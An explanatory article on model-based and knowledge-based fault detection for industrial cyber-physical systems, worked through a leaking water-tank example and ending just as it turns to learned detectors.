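# Machine Learning and Model-Based Methods for Detecting Faults in Safety-Critical Industrial Systems

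## What is a fault detector, and what makes detection hard?

A fault detector is a program or device that monitors measurements from a machine and raises an alarm when part of the machine stops behaving as it should. Aircraft, cars, power stations and chemical plants all have them. These are cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes that computers measure and control. According to the *cyber physical systems* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, the computational and physical parts together define how such a system behaves. Engineers have derived detectors from mathematical models of the process since the 1970s, and more recently they have used machine learning to build them from recorded data. Detection is hard with either approach, mostly because measurements are noisy, real faults are rare, and the control system tends to cancel the symptoms.

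### Faults, failures and anomalies

Control engineers use a standard vocabulary published by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). Its *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some characteristic property of a system from its acceptable condition, and a failure as the loss of a function that the system has to perform. A worn pump bearing is a fault, and a pump that no longer delivers water has failed. A fault does not always lead to a failure, but when it does, a detector is most useful in the time between the two. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) distinguishes abrupt faults, which appear as a sudden step, from incipient faults, which develop gradually, and intermittent faults, which come and go.

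Other professions use the same words differently, which causes confusion. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, Lundteigen and Rausand treat a failure as an event and a fault as the state of an item that cannot perform its function, so the fault comes after the failure. In NASA's (2012) draft handbook on managing spacecraft faults, a fault is the cause that explains a failure. The control engineers' sense suits detection best because it includes faults that have not yet harmed the system.

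An anomaly is any unusual pattern in the measurements, whether or not a fault caused it. A plant starting up after a holiday will produce many anomalies even when nothing is broken. Detection means deciding whether a fault is present, and isolation means deciding which component has it.

A detector can raise an alarm when there is no fault (a false alarm), raise none when there is one (a missed detection), or raise a correct alarm too late. The detection delay is the time between the start of the fault and the alarm, and how much delay is tolerable depends on the process. NASA's handbook uses the term "time to criticality" for the time that the effects of a failure take to spread and irrevocably compromise an objective of the system. Detection and response together have to fit within that time. Delay is hard to compare across detectors, and *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware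 Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) leaves it out of the main comparison because it depends so heavily on how the alarms are processed afterwards.

### The kinds of detector, and what an alarm sets off

Model-based detectors include both physics-based and knowledge-based ones. A physics-based detector compares measurements with the predictions of equations that describe the system. The difference, called the residual, stays near zero while the system is healthy. To isolate faults as well as detect them, engineers can run a bank of residual generators, one per fault and decoupled from each other, as *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) explains. A knowledge-based detector applies expert knowledge written as if-then rules, logical descriptions, or fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could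 produce it.

A learned detector gets its decision rule from recorded data, through statistics or machine learning. According to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), engineers using advanced methods usually train a model to reproduce fault-free recordings, and the detector raises an alarm when the model's reconstruction error on new data exceeds a preset threshold.

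A fault detector's output may only light a lamp in a control room or generate a maintenance order. Isermann separates this kind of monitoring from automatic protection, where the system counteracts a dangerous state itself, for instance by shutting down. He also separates it from supervision with diagnosis, where the system works out what is wrong before choosing a countermeasure. One of his examples is the valve that regulates cabin pressure in a passenger aircraft. Two electric motors can drive it, with one on standby, so the detector has to establish that the running motor is faulty before the system switches to the other.

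The harm an error does depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm wastes some of a mechanic's time if it generates a maintenance order, but stops production if it shuts down a plant. For production lines, *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists waste, downtime and a loss of trust in the detector as consequences of false alarms. A missed detection there sends a defective product on to the next stage, and how serious that is depends on the product.

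### A tank with two faults

A small example makes the trade-off concrete. A pump feeds a water tank, and the level in the tank follows

h(k+1) = 0.9h(k) + 0.5u(k) − d

where h(k) is the level at time step k, u(k) is the pump input and d is the loss through a leak, which is zero in a healthy tank. A tenth of the water drains through the ordinary outlet at each step. With the pump input at 0.4, the inflow is 0.2 per step and the level settles at 2, where the outflow is also 0.2. A sensor reads the level with random noise whose standard deviation is 0.05.

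The tank can develop two faults, a sensor bias that makes the reading 0.2 too high and a leak of d = 0.1 per step.

Suppose first that the pump input stays fixed at 0.4. The level should then be 2, and the simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the reading differs from 2 by more than some threshold. If the noise follows the normal (bell-curve) distribution, the chances on any single check are these:

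| Threshold | False alarm, healthy tank | Alarm when the sensor has the 0.2 bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (1 standard deviation) | 31.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.10 (2) | 4.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.15 (3) | 0.27% | 84.1% |
| 0.20 (4) | 0.006% | 50% |
| 0.25 (5) | 0.00006% | 15.9% |

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed detections. The false-alarm column holds for any residual with normally distributed noise, and *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rates for thresholds of one to four standard deviations. The paper calls the complement, 99.7% at three standard deviations, the "detection probability", which is misleading because it is the probability that a healthy system raises no alarm. The chance of detecting a fault depends on the fault's size as well as the threshold.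 At three standard deviations, a bias of 0.2 triggers an alarm on 84% of checks, and a bias of 0.1 on only 16%.

The same trade-off between false alarms and missed faults appears in tests on more realistic systems. In *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026), a detector for a simulated wind farm, designed mainly to limit false alarms, had a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% but missed three of nine faults. One missed fault, in a generator-speed signal, produced a deviation no bigger than the normal variability of the residual. Another, in a power sensor, was brief and small. The paper acknowledges that the detector misses too many faults to be used alone where safety depends on it.

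The leak, by contrast, looks easy to detect when the pump input is fixed. The level is 0.27 too low after three steps, already past the strictest threshold in the table, and ends up 1.0 too low. But few tanks are run this way.

### How feedback control hides a fault

A real tank would normally have a feedback controller, which compares the level reading with a set point and adjusts the pump until the two agree. Suppose the set point is 2. When the leak starts, the level dips briefly and the controller raises the pump input. To hold the level at 2, the pump now has to replace 0.2 of ordinary outflow plus 0.1 of leakage per step, which takes an input of 0.6. Once the tank has settled, the level reading is the same as before the leak, and only the pump input has changed, from 0.4 to 0.6.

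The biased sensor is worse in one respect, because the controller lowers the water until the reading is back at 2, which leaves the true level at 1.8.

| Tank, after settling | True level | Average reading | Pump input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Leak | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Sensor bias | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.36 |

A detector that uses only the settled level reading cannot find either fault, however good its algorithm. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) makes the same point about a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, where, if the controller does not allow for a fault in the current sensor, the measured current converges to the set point but the true current does not.

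A controller often hides a fault by compensating for it, which engineers call masking. In fault 5 of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers routinely test detectors, the temperature of the cooling water entering a condenser changes suddenly. About ten hours later all 41 measurements are back where they were, according to *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), and only the controller's command for the cooling-water flow stays shifted. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a similar case on a distillation column. When the cooling water was 3 K warmer than normal, the column pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar and then returned to its set point, while the cooling valve went from about 60% to 69% open.

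In *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) showed that feedback control can hide a fault. They simulated a hovercraft steering through five set points and cut the thrust of its left motor by 20%. When they replayed the motor commands from a healthy run, with no feedback, the craft went visibly off course after the second set point. With the feedback controller on, it followed the set points, which hid the fault.

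Monitoring the controller's output too would help, but a shift in the pump input does not prove that there is a leak, since a neighbour drawing more water from the tank would produce the same shift. In IFAC's vocabulary, an unknown input of this kind is called a disturbance. The line between faults and disturbances is not always clear, even to specialists. The Bayesian network study above treats a change in cooling-water temperature as a fault to be detected, whereas *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses a very similar change, in the reactor's cooling water, as an external disturbance to test whether a method can tell it apart from a real change in the plant.

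In *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues track the controller's effort and the remaining error, and compare the relationship between the two with the one they found in healthy operation. They take a departure that fades as a sign of a disturbance and one that lasts as a sign of a fault. Their tests are simulations, and persistence seems an imperfect guide because disturbances can also last, as when a warm summer heats a plant's cooling water for weeks.

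A controller can mask a fault only until its actuator reaches its limit. If the tank's pump could deliver no more than 0.55, the leak would eventually pull the level down to 1.75, and by then the pump would have no spare capacity. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes the same pattern for stability, where a controller can hold a system at its equilibrium while the system becomes less stable, until the instability appears suddenly.

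Something like this happened to Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 that crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on January 9, 1997, killing all 29 people on board. According to the *Embraer EMB-120RT* page of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, investigators attributed the crash to ice on the wings combined with low airspeed, which led to a loss of control after the autopilot disconnected automatically. The FAA's *Comair Findings* states that the pilots, flying on autopilot through a series of turns and descents, might not have perceived the airplane's gradually deteriorating performance. Ice is not strictly a component fault, but a controller that compensates for a growing problem hides it from a crew just as it hides a leak from a level sensor.

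### The arithmetic of rare faults

Even when nothing masks a fault, the rarity of faults can make most alarms false. Suppose the tank develops one fault per 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous running. The detector checks once a second, and each check of a healthy tank has a 0.0001 probability of raising a false alarm. A threshold of 3.9 standard deviations, which looks strict in the table above, gives roughly this probability. The 10,000 hours contain 36 million checks, so the detector raises about 3,600 false alarms for each real fault, or one every 2.8 hours. An operator who inspects the tank after an alarm will almost never find anything wrong, even if the detector catches every fault.

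People tend to get this wrong because they look at the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

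Axelsson studied software that detects computer break-ins. Suppose a small installation has a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusive record and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. These numbers were assumed, but later measurements have been at least as discouraging. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a real security centre with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts correctly matched activity that had an innocent explanation, so noise is not the only source of useless alarms. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) applies the same reasoning to inspecting structures for damage.

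One response is to raise the threshold. To get down to one false alarm per real fault, the tank's detector would need a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 36 million per check, which requires a threshold of about 5.6 standard deviations, or 0.28. The 0.2 bias would then trigger an alarm on only 6% of checks, so detecting it would take 17 checks on average. With feedback running, the controller may well have pulled the reading back to the set point by then.

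It works better to keep the looser threshold but raise an alarm only after two crossings in a row. The expected number of false alarms in 10,000 hours then drops from 3,600 to 0.36, and the detector takes about five checks on average to catch the bias. This calculation assumes that the noise on one check is independent of the noise on the next. Real sensor noise is often correlated between checks, so the gain in practice would be smaller. In simulations of a group of connected vehicles in *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026), judging over a window of 15 time steps (0.75 seconds) also made false alarms less likely, but it required more computation and added a slight delay.

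Large systems are more prone to false alarms because every sensor adds its own checks. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for computing facilities in space, considers a case with 100,000 measurement channels, each tested once a second, which adds up to 8.64 billion tests a day. Limiting chance alarms to one every ten days would require a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations on each channel, which can make slowly developing faults hard to detect. The study recommends keeping hard limits for immediate dangers and otherwise accumulating evidence from how long a deviation lasts, how fast readings change, and how channels compare with one another.

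Axelsson expected that people would soon learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false, even if there were few enough to investigate. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) provides some evidence for this from industry. Three of the people interviewed received an email whenever a commercial monitoring tool detected a potential anomaly, and false alarms had led them to ignore the emails.

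## How do physics-based and knowledge-based detectors work?

Because of the controller, detecting the tank's leak required knowing the pump input as well as the level. An input of 0.6 should fill a healthy tank to 3, but the level was 2. Physics-based detectors make this kind of comparison at every time step. Knowledge-based detectors need fewer numbers, or none.

### Redundancy without extra sensors

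A detector can tell that a measurement is wrong only if it has another way to determine the same quantity. The obvious way is to add sensors, since with three identical ones, a vote identifies the one that disagrees. Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues (2003), in *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part I*, call this hardware redundancy and note that its extra cost and space limit it mostly to aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants. Voting also cannot detect a leak, because three working level sensors on a leaking tank will still agree.

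Analytical redundancy uses equations that link the measurements already available. Some link measurements taken at the same moment, such as the balance of flows at a pipe junction. Others link measurements over time, as the tank's equation does.

Let y(k) be the sensor reading, which is the true level plus noise v(k). The detector doesn't know the true level, but it can predict each reading from the one before and the pump input, and subtract the prediction:

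r(k) = y(k) − 0.9y(k−1) − 0.5u(k−1)

Control engineers call this a parity relation, where parity means consistency. It works because the unknown level drops out. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give a general method for larger systems, which they credit to Chow and Willsky (1984). The last few readings form a column Y = Qx + RU, where x is the unknown starting state, U holds the known inputs, and Q and R come from the model. Multiplying by a row of weights w with wQ = 0 removes the state and leaves w(Y − RU) = 0, which contains only known quantities. For two readings from the tank, Q is the column (1, 0.9) and w is (−0.9, 1), which gives the formula above.

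In a healthy tank, r(k) is v(k) − 0.9v(k−1). Its standard deviation is 0.05 × √(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.067, higher than the sensor noise of 0.05 because two readings contribute.

The leak removes 0.1 at every step, so it shifts r by −0.1 for as long as it lasts. Feedback doesn't change this shift, because the formula includes the controller's adjustments to the pump. Once the leaking tank has settled, r averages 2 − 1.8 − 0.3 = −0.1.

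The sensor bias instead makes r jump by 0.2 when it appears, because the new reading is 0.2 too high and the old one is correct. One step later both readings are too high, and the shift drops to 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations (0.202), the chances of an alarm are as follows.

| Condition | Shift in r, first step | Shift in r, later | Alarm, first step | Alarm, each later step |
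|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Leak | −0.10 | −0.10 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Sensor bias | +0.20 | +0.02 | 49% | 0.4% |

So the detector has one good chance to catch the bias, with about even odds, when it first appears. After that, the faulty sensor looks nearly healthy, because the equation tests whether successive readings fit together, and readings that are all wrong by the same amount fit together quite well. If the bias grows over a hundred steps, there is no jump to detect.

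*Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) applies the parity method to the cavities of a large X-ray laser in Germany. It uses a model because a good description of the cavities already existed and the method needs no large training set. According to the paper, the residual of a real system is never exactly zero because unmeasured disturbances always affect it, so the method applies a statistical test to the residual.

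### Observers and Kalman filters

The parity relation takes the last reading at face value, noise included. An observer instead keeps a running estimate x̂ of the level and corrects it partially after each reading:

x̂(k+1) = 0.9x̂(k) + 0.5u(k) + L(y(k) − x̂(k))

The residual is y(k) − x̂(k), and the designer chooses the gain L. At L = 0.9, the old estimate cancels out and the residual equals the parity residual. A smaller L puts more weight on the model and less on the latest reading, so the effect of a persistent fault accumulates in the residual.

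A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain minimises the estimation error for given levels of process and sensor noise. If the tank's inflow also fluctuates at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02 per step, the best gain is about 0.25.

| Residual | Noise (standard deviation) | Leak, first step | Leak, settled | Bias, first step | Bias, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity relation (L = 0.9) | 0.070 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
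| Kalman filter (L = 0.25) | 0.059 | −0.10 | −0.29 | +0.20 | +0.06 |

The leak now ends up nearly five standard deviations from zero, compared with about one and a half with the parity residual. The settled bias is still only one standard deviation from zero.

*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) explains why the prediction errors of a Kalman filter, called innovations, suit fault detection. If the model is right, each innovation is uncorrelated with those before it (the sequence is "white"), and the filter's equations give its variance in advance. A detector can therefore look for changes in the innovations' average, spread or correlation.

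Parity relations and observers come from different traditions, but Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report Gertler's result that they lead to identical or equivalent residuals once the designer has fixed what the residual should respond to. According to *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), every observer-based residual for a linear system has the form R(M̂y − N̂u), where M̂ and N̂ come from the model and R is any stable filter. In the tank example, M̂y − N̂u is the parity residual, and the Kalman innovation is 0.65 times the previous innovation plus the current parity residual.

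Engineers can also use an unknown-input observer, which ignores a disturbance by tracking only the combinations of system variables that the disturbance cannot affect. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that each disturbance removed this way leaves less freedom for telling faults apart. In the tank, no freedom is left over, so any residual that is unaffected by a neighbour's extra draw is also unaffected by the leak.

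### From residual to alarm

The simplest decision rule is a fixed threshold. It has to be wide enough for the worst healthy conditions, which makes it too wide the rest of the time. An adaptive threshold changes with the operating point. If the tank's outflow coefficient of 0.9 is uncertain by ±0.03, the error in the prediction grows with the level, and a suitable threshold is

T(k) = 0.2 + 0.03|y(k−1)|

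This is 0.26 at a level of 2 and 0.32 at a level of 4. A fixed threshold for a tank that runs at any level up to 4 would have to be 0.32.

Neither rule remembers anything. A leak that shifts r by −0.1 at each step leaves plenty of evidence over ten steps, and a threshold on single values throws most of it away. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps it. *The CUSUM algorithm* (2014) traces it to Page in 1954. At each step the test adds the logarithm of how much likelier the new value is under the fault than under healthy operation, and it resets to zero whenever the total goes negative:

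g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + ln[p₁(r(k)) / p₀(r(k))]), with an alarm when g(k) exceeds h

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probability densities of r without and with the fault. For normally distributed noise and a shift of known size, the logarithm is proportional to the distance of r(k) from the midpoint between its healthy and faulty averages. For the tank's leak, the test simplifies to

g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) − r(k) − 0.05)

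In a healthy tank, g falls by 0.05 per step on average and stays near zero, while with the leak it rises by 0.05 per step. For the parity residual with sensor noise as the only noise and h = 0.2, the probability of a false alarm is about 1 in 10,000 per step, and the test detects the leak after about four steps. A plain threshold with the same false-alarm rate, at r = −0.25, would take nearly 80 steps on average. This example somewhat favors the test, because each noise value enters r once with weight 1 and again with weight −0.9, so most of it cancels in the sum.

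To use Page's test, a designer must specify the size of the shift in advance. If the size is unknown, the designer can use the smallest shift that matters, but the test is then optimal only for that size. *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps* (Willsky and Jones, 1976) addresses jumps of unknown size at unknown times. The method runs a Kalman filter that assumes no fault, then finds the fault size and starting time that best explain the innovations.

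The method relies on a signature ρ(j), which is the shift that a fault of size 1 causes in the innovation j steps after it starts. The model gives this in advance. If γ(i) is the innovation at step i and V its variance, then for each possible starting time θ the test computes

d = Σ ρ(i−θ)γ(i)/V and C = Σ ρ(i−θ)²/V, summing from i = θ to the present step k

The best estimate of the fault's size is d/C, and the evidence for the fault is ℓ = d²/C. The detector raises an alarm when the largest ℓ over all starting times exceeds a threshold. For one given starting time, ℓ exceeds 15 in about one in 10,000 cases when the tank is healthy. When the tank leaks, ℓ at the true starting time averages about 24 by the third step.

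Running the test with several signatures also helps isolate the fault. The leak's signature in the tank grows with time and the bias's signature fades, so the one that fits better indicates which fault occurred. Each new step adds another possible starting time, which increases the computation, so in practice engineers consider only starting times within a recent window. A longer window makes the test more sensitive to slow faults but takes more computation.

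Willsky also describes a multiple-model method, which runs one Kalman filter for each hypothesis, such as "healthy" or "valve stuck", and uses Bayes' rule to update each hypothesis's probability according to how well its filter predicts. If a hypothesis has been wrong for hours, its probability falls to near zero, or exactly zero after rounding, and cannot recover when the hypothesis becomes true. Willsky prevents this by setting a minimum probability, and found that minimums from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ worked.

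### Telling faults apart

Isolating a fault usually requires several residuals, and a fault signature matrix records which residuals respond to which faults. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, and consider three faults: a leak, a pump that delivers less than commanded, and a bias in sensor 1. In the table, a 1 means that the residual responds to the fault.

| Residual | Leak | Weak pump | Sensor 1 biased |
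|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, from sensor 1 and the pump command | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r₂, from sensor 2 and the pump command | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₃, sensor 1 minus sensor 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A fault whose column contains only zeros is undetectable, and the pattern of alarms cannot distinguish faults with identical columns. With one level sensor, the matrix would have only its first row, and all three faults would look alike. The second sensor separates the bias from the other two. The leak and the weak pump still have the same column, and a third level sensor would not help, since both faults leave less water in the tank than the pump command implies. A flow meter on the pump's outlet would distinguish them, because a fourth residual comparing the measured flow with the command responds to the weak pump but not to the leak.

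The matrix leaves out the size and timing of the shifts, which sometimes carry further information. The leak takes 0.1 per step whatever the pump is doing, whereas a weak pump's shortfall grows with the command. An operator could tell the two faults apart by running the pump at two speeds and comparing the shifts, but not while the pump runs at a constant speed.

Structural analysis can show this before a fault occurs, or even before the tank is built, because it needs only a list of which variables appear in which equations. The tank with one sensor has three equations: a water balance (which a leak would violate), a pump equation (which a weak pump would violate) and a sensor equation (which a bias would violate). The two unknowns are the inflow and the level, which counts as one unknown even though it changes over time. With three equations and two unknowns, one equation is left over,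 which makes a residual possible.

*Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) gives the exact structural conditions for detecting and isolating faults. A fault is structurally detectable if its equation lies in the overdetermined part of the model, which has more equations than unknowns. Fault A is structurally isolable from fault B if A's equation is still in the overdetermined part after B's equation is deleted. Deleting the water balance from the one-sensor tank leaves two equations for two unknowns, so no part is overdetermined and no fault is isolable from the leak. With a second level sensor, the same deletion leaves two sensor equations for one level, so the bias is isolable from the leak but the weak pump still is not. Adding the flow meter as well makes every pair of these faults isolable.

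Software does this counting on models with hundreds of equations, using the Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition to find the overdetermined part. The analysis needs no parameter values, so designers can use it early (*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, 2019). *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) applied it to the hydraulics that adjust the angle of a wind turbine's blades. Adding sensors to the existing design did not improve isolability. When the study started from a plant with fewer sensors, six measurements gave the best structural result: the position of each of the three cylinders and the pressure in one of each cylinder's two chambers.

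Structural analysis gives an upper limit on what a detector can do. If it finds two faults inseparable, no choice of thresholds will distinguish them by their alarm patterns. Even when it finds them separable, noise may hide the difference, or the equations may be impossible to solve in the order a residual requires. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (2017) addresses the second problem for drones by searching, among the residuals a computer can evaluate, for those that need the least computation.

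### Limit checks, expert rules and fault trees

Many plants have no equations accurate enough for physics-based detection, but they do have people who know how the equipment fails. The oldest way to use that knowledge is a limit check, such as an alarm when the level falls below 1.5. According to Isermann, limit and trend checks usually cannot diagnose a fault. They also miss the masked leak, because the level never leaves its normal range.

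An expert system goes further by combining symptoms. One rule might be to suspect a leak if the pump input has risen by a third and the level is steady. An inference engine, the program that applies the rules, chains them until it reaches a conclusion. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part II* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and Kavuri, 2003) calls such knowledge shallow, because the rules contain no physics and fail in any condition that their writers did not foresee. The leak rule would be wrong whenever the neighbour drew more water, unless its writers had allowed for that.

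A signed digraph is a diagram of causes and effects with a plus or minus sign on each arrow. It keeps some of the physics but leaves out the numbers. In the tank, more inflow raises the level, a higher level raises the outflow, and more outflow lowers the level. To diagnose a fault, a program starts from the abnormal variables and follows the arrows backwards to causes that would explain all of them. Early versions had trouble with feedback because a controlled variable can pass on a disturbance without deviating itself, which breaks the chain of abnormal variables. Oyeleye and Kramer (1988) addressed this by adding arrows that bypass such variables.

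Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault trees in 1961. The analyst defines the system, starts from one unwanted event, and traces its causes back to basic failures that need no further explanation. AND and OR gates join the causes.

Suppose the unwanted event is the tank running dry, and the tank has a main pump and a standby. The tank runs dry if it ruptures OR if the main pump AND the standby both fail. The analyst then lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that produce the event. Here they are {rupture} and {main pump, standby}. If the yearly probability is 0.001 for a rupture and 0.02 for each pump failing, with no repairs during the year, the probability of the tank running dry is about 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0014.

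That figure assumes that the pumps fail independently. If both run off one power supply with a 0.005 probability of failing each year, the true figure is about 0.0064, more than four times as high. A fault tree that omits the supply would still give the lower figure. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues warn that a fault tree is "only as good as the mental model conceived by the developer" and that no formal method exists for checking its accuracy.

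A fault tree describes what could go wrong but takes no measurements, so it cannot detect faults on its own. Ulerich and Powers (1988) turned one into a detector by using an AND gate to join each basic failure to live data that would confirm it.

### Diagnosis from a description of normal behaviour

Consistency-based diagnosis starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works, so it doesn't need the list of possible faults that expert rules and fault trees start from. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave this approach a formal basis. De Kleer and Williams independently arrived at the same characterisation of diagnoses, though less formally.

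Reiter's theory takes a list of components, a set of observations and a system description made of logical statements such as "if this component is not abnormal, its output is such and such". A diagnosis program first assumes that every component is normal. If that assumption contradicts the observations, at least one component is faulty, and the program looks for the smallest sets of components whose removal from the assumption resolves the contradiction.

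The tank has a pump P and level sensors S1 and S2, and we assume that the tank itself is sound. The pump input is fixed at 0.4, so the level should be 2.0. S2 reads 2.0, but S1 reads 1.5, a gap much too large to be noise.

If P and S1 both worked, S1 would read 2.0. It does not, so at least one of them is faulty, and Reiter calls {P, S1} a conflict set. If S1 and S2 both worked, they would agree, but they do not, so {S1, S2} is another conflict set. P and S2 are consistent with each other.

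A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that includes at least one from every conflict. S1 belongs to both conflicts, so {S1} is a diagnosis. The only other one is {P, S2}, where the pump is weak, the level really is 1.5, and the second sensor wrongly reads 2.0. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly these minimal "hitting sets" of the conflicts, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still builds on that property.

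The single fault is more likely if components fail independently, but under the theory both diagnoses remain possible until there is more evidence. Suppose someone lowers a dipstick into the tank and finds 1.5. S2 and P are then each in conflict on their own. The only remaining diagnosis is {P, S2}, so S1 is no longer suspected.

Finding conflicts takes a lot of computation because each one needs a logical proof. Reiter's algorithm builds a tree of partial diagnoses and computes a new conflict only when the known ones don't show whether a partial diagnosis is complete. On an adding circuit with five gates, it needed two of the 12 possible conflict sets to find all three diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that the published version could miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and supplied a corrected version with a proof. Reiter also warned that no algorithm can find the diagnoses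 for every system described in first-order logic, although it is possible for digital circuits and linear electronic ones.

### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA tested a diagnosis program of this family, Livingstone, on the space probe Deep Space 1. Livingstone was part of the Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities without detailed instructions from the ground. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), Livingstone tracked the commands sent to the hardware and the events reported by monitoring software, and used a model of the spacecraft to infer the state of each device. When a device was in the wrong state, Livingstone used the same model to recommend a recovery action.

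The team injected the faults in software so that they looked real to the Remote Agent. A two-day run began on 17 May with a simulated camera switch stuck in the "on" position. When the Remote Agent failed to turn the camera off, it replaced its plan with one that left the camera on. The following morning it did not shut down the ion engine when it should have, because two threads of the plan-execution software, which was separate from Livingstone, were each waiting for the other. This deadlock had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

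The controllers stopped the run with about 70% of its objectives met. Within about ten hours the team designed and tested a six-hour run with three more simulated failures, which flew that Friday and met the remaining objectives. The title of the announcement by JPL, which ran the mission, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), is therefore accurate. But the six-hour run had a second unexpected problem when supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state. The Remote Agent's estimate of the spacecraft's state then no longer matched its actual state, and the mismatch did no harm only by luck.

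NASA later tested a more powerful version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults, according to *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, a Space.com report. These flights are good evidence that such a program can run on a spacecraft's computer (Deep Space 1 had a 20 MHz processor) and recover from faults its developers had planned. They provide only weak evidence of how it would handle unplanned faults, where a method without a fault list should have an advantage.

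### What the methods cost

Physics-based detectors need a mathematical model of the system. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues wrote in 2003 that complexity, nonlinearity and a lack of good data often made an accurate model very difficult or even impractical to develop. Most applications of these quantitative methods were in aerospace, mechanical and electrical engineering, with few in chemical plants, where a large site might have 1,500 measured variables. Knowledge-based methods such as signed digraphs, fault trees and expert systems avoid the equations, but Chiang and Braatz (2003), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, name the time needed to build them as their main limitation in large plants.

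An imperfect model also makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose the tank's true outflow coefficient is 0.85, but the model uses 0.9. At a level of 2, the parity residual then averages −0.1 in a healthy tank, the same as it would with the leak. A CUSUM test accumulates this error just as it would a fault, and would raise an alarm within a few steps. The engineer has to raise the threshold, or the test's allowance of 0.05, until the healthy tank stops triggering alarms, but then leaks of 0.1 go unnoticed. Re-estimating the coefficient from data would fix this, provided the tank was not already leaking when the data were recorded.

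Model error of this kind is difficult because its effect depends on the operating point. At a level of 4, the shift would be −0.2, while a constant leak would still give −0.1. Control engineers call the coefficient error multiplicative and the leak additive. Most of the methods in the 2003 review handled only additive disturbances. The review describes this as a general limitation, since severe modelling errors in practice tend to be multiplicative.

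Detectors can also miss faults and interactions that the model leaves out. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues state that if a fault is not specifically modelled, there is "no guarantee that the residuals will be able to detect it". Some unmodelled faults would still be detected. The tank's parity residual, for example, would react to a leak even if its designer had never thought of leaks. But a residual can miss a fault that affects the measurements in the same way as a disturbance the designer deliberately removed from the residual, or a fault that affects something the equations leave out.

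Consistency-based diagnosis doesn't need a list of faults, but its description of how the components connect can still be wrong. Suppose both of the tank's level sensors measure through one connecting pipe, and sludge partly blocks it, so both read 1.7 when the true level is 2.0. The model treats the sensors as separate and finds the conflicts {P, S1} and {P, S2}, which give the diagnoses {P} and {S1, S2}. The single-fault diagnosis looks far more likely, so a maintenance crew would be sent to replace a working pump.

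## How do learned detectors work?

The diagnosis program misdiagnosed the blocked pipe because someone had described the tank wrongly. Learned detectors avoid that risk by relying on recordings, but what they can report depends on what those recordings contain.

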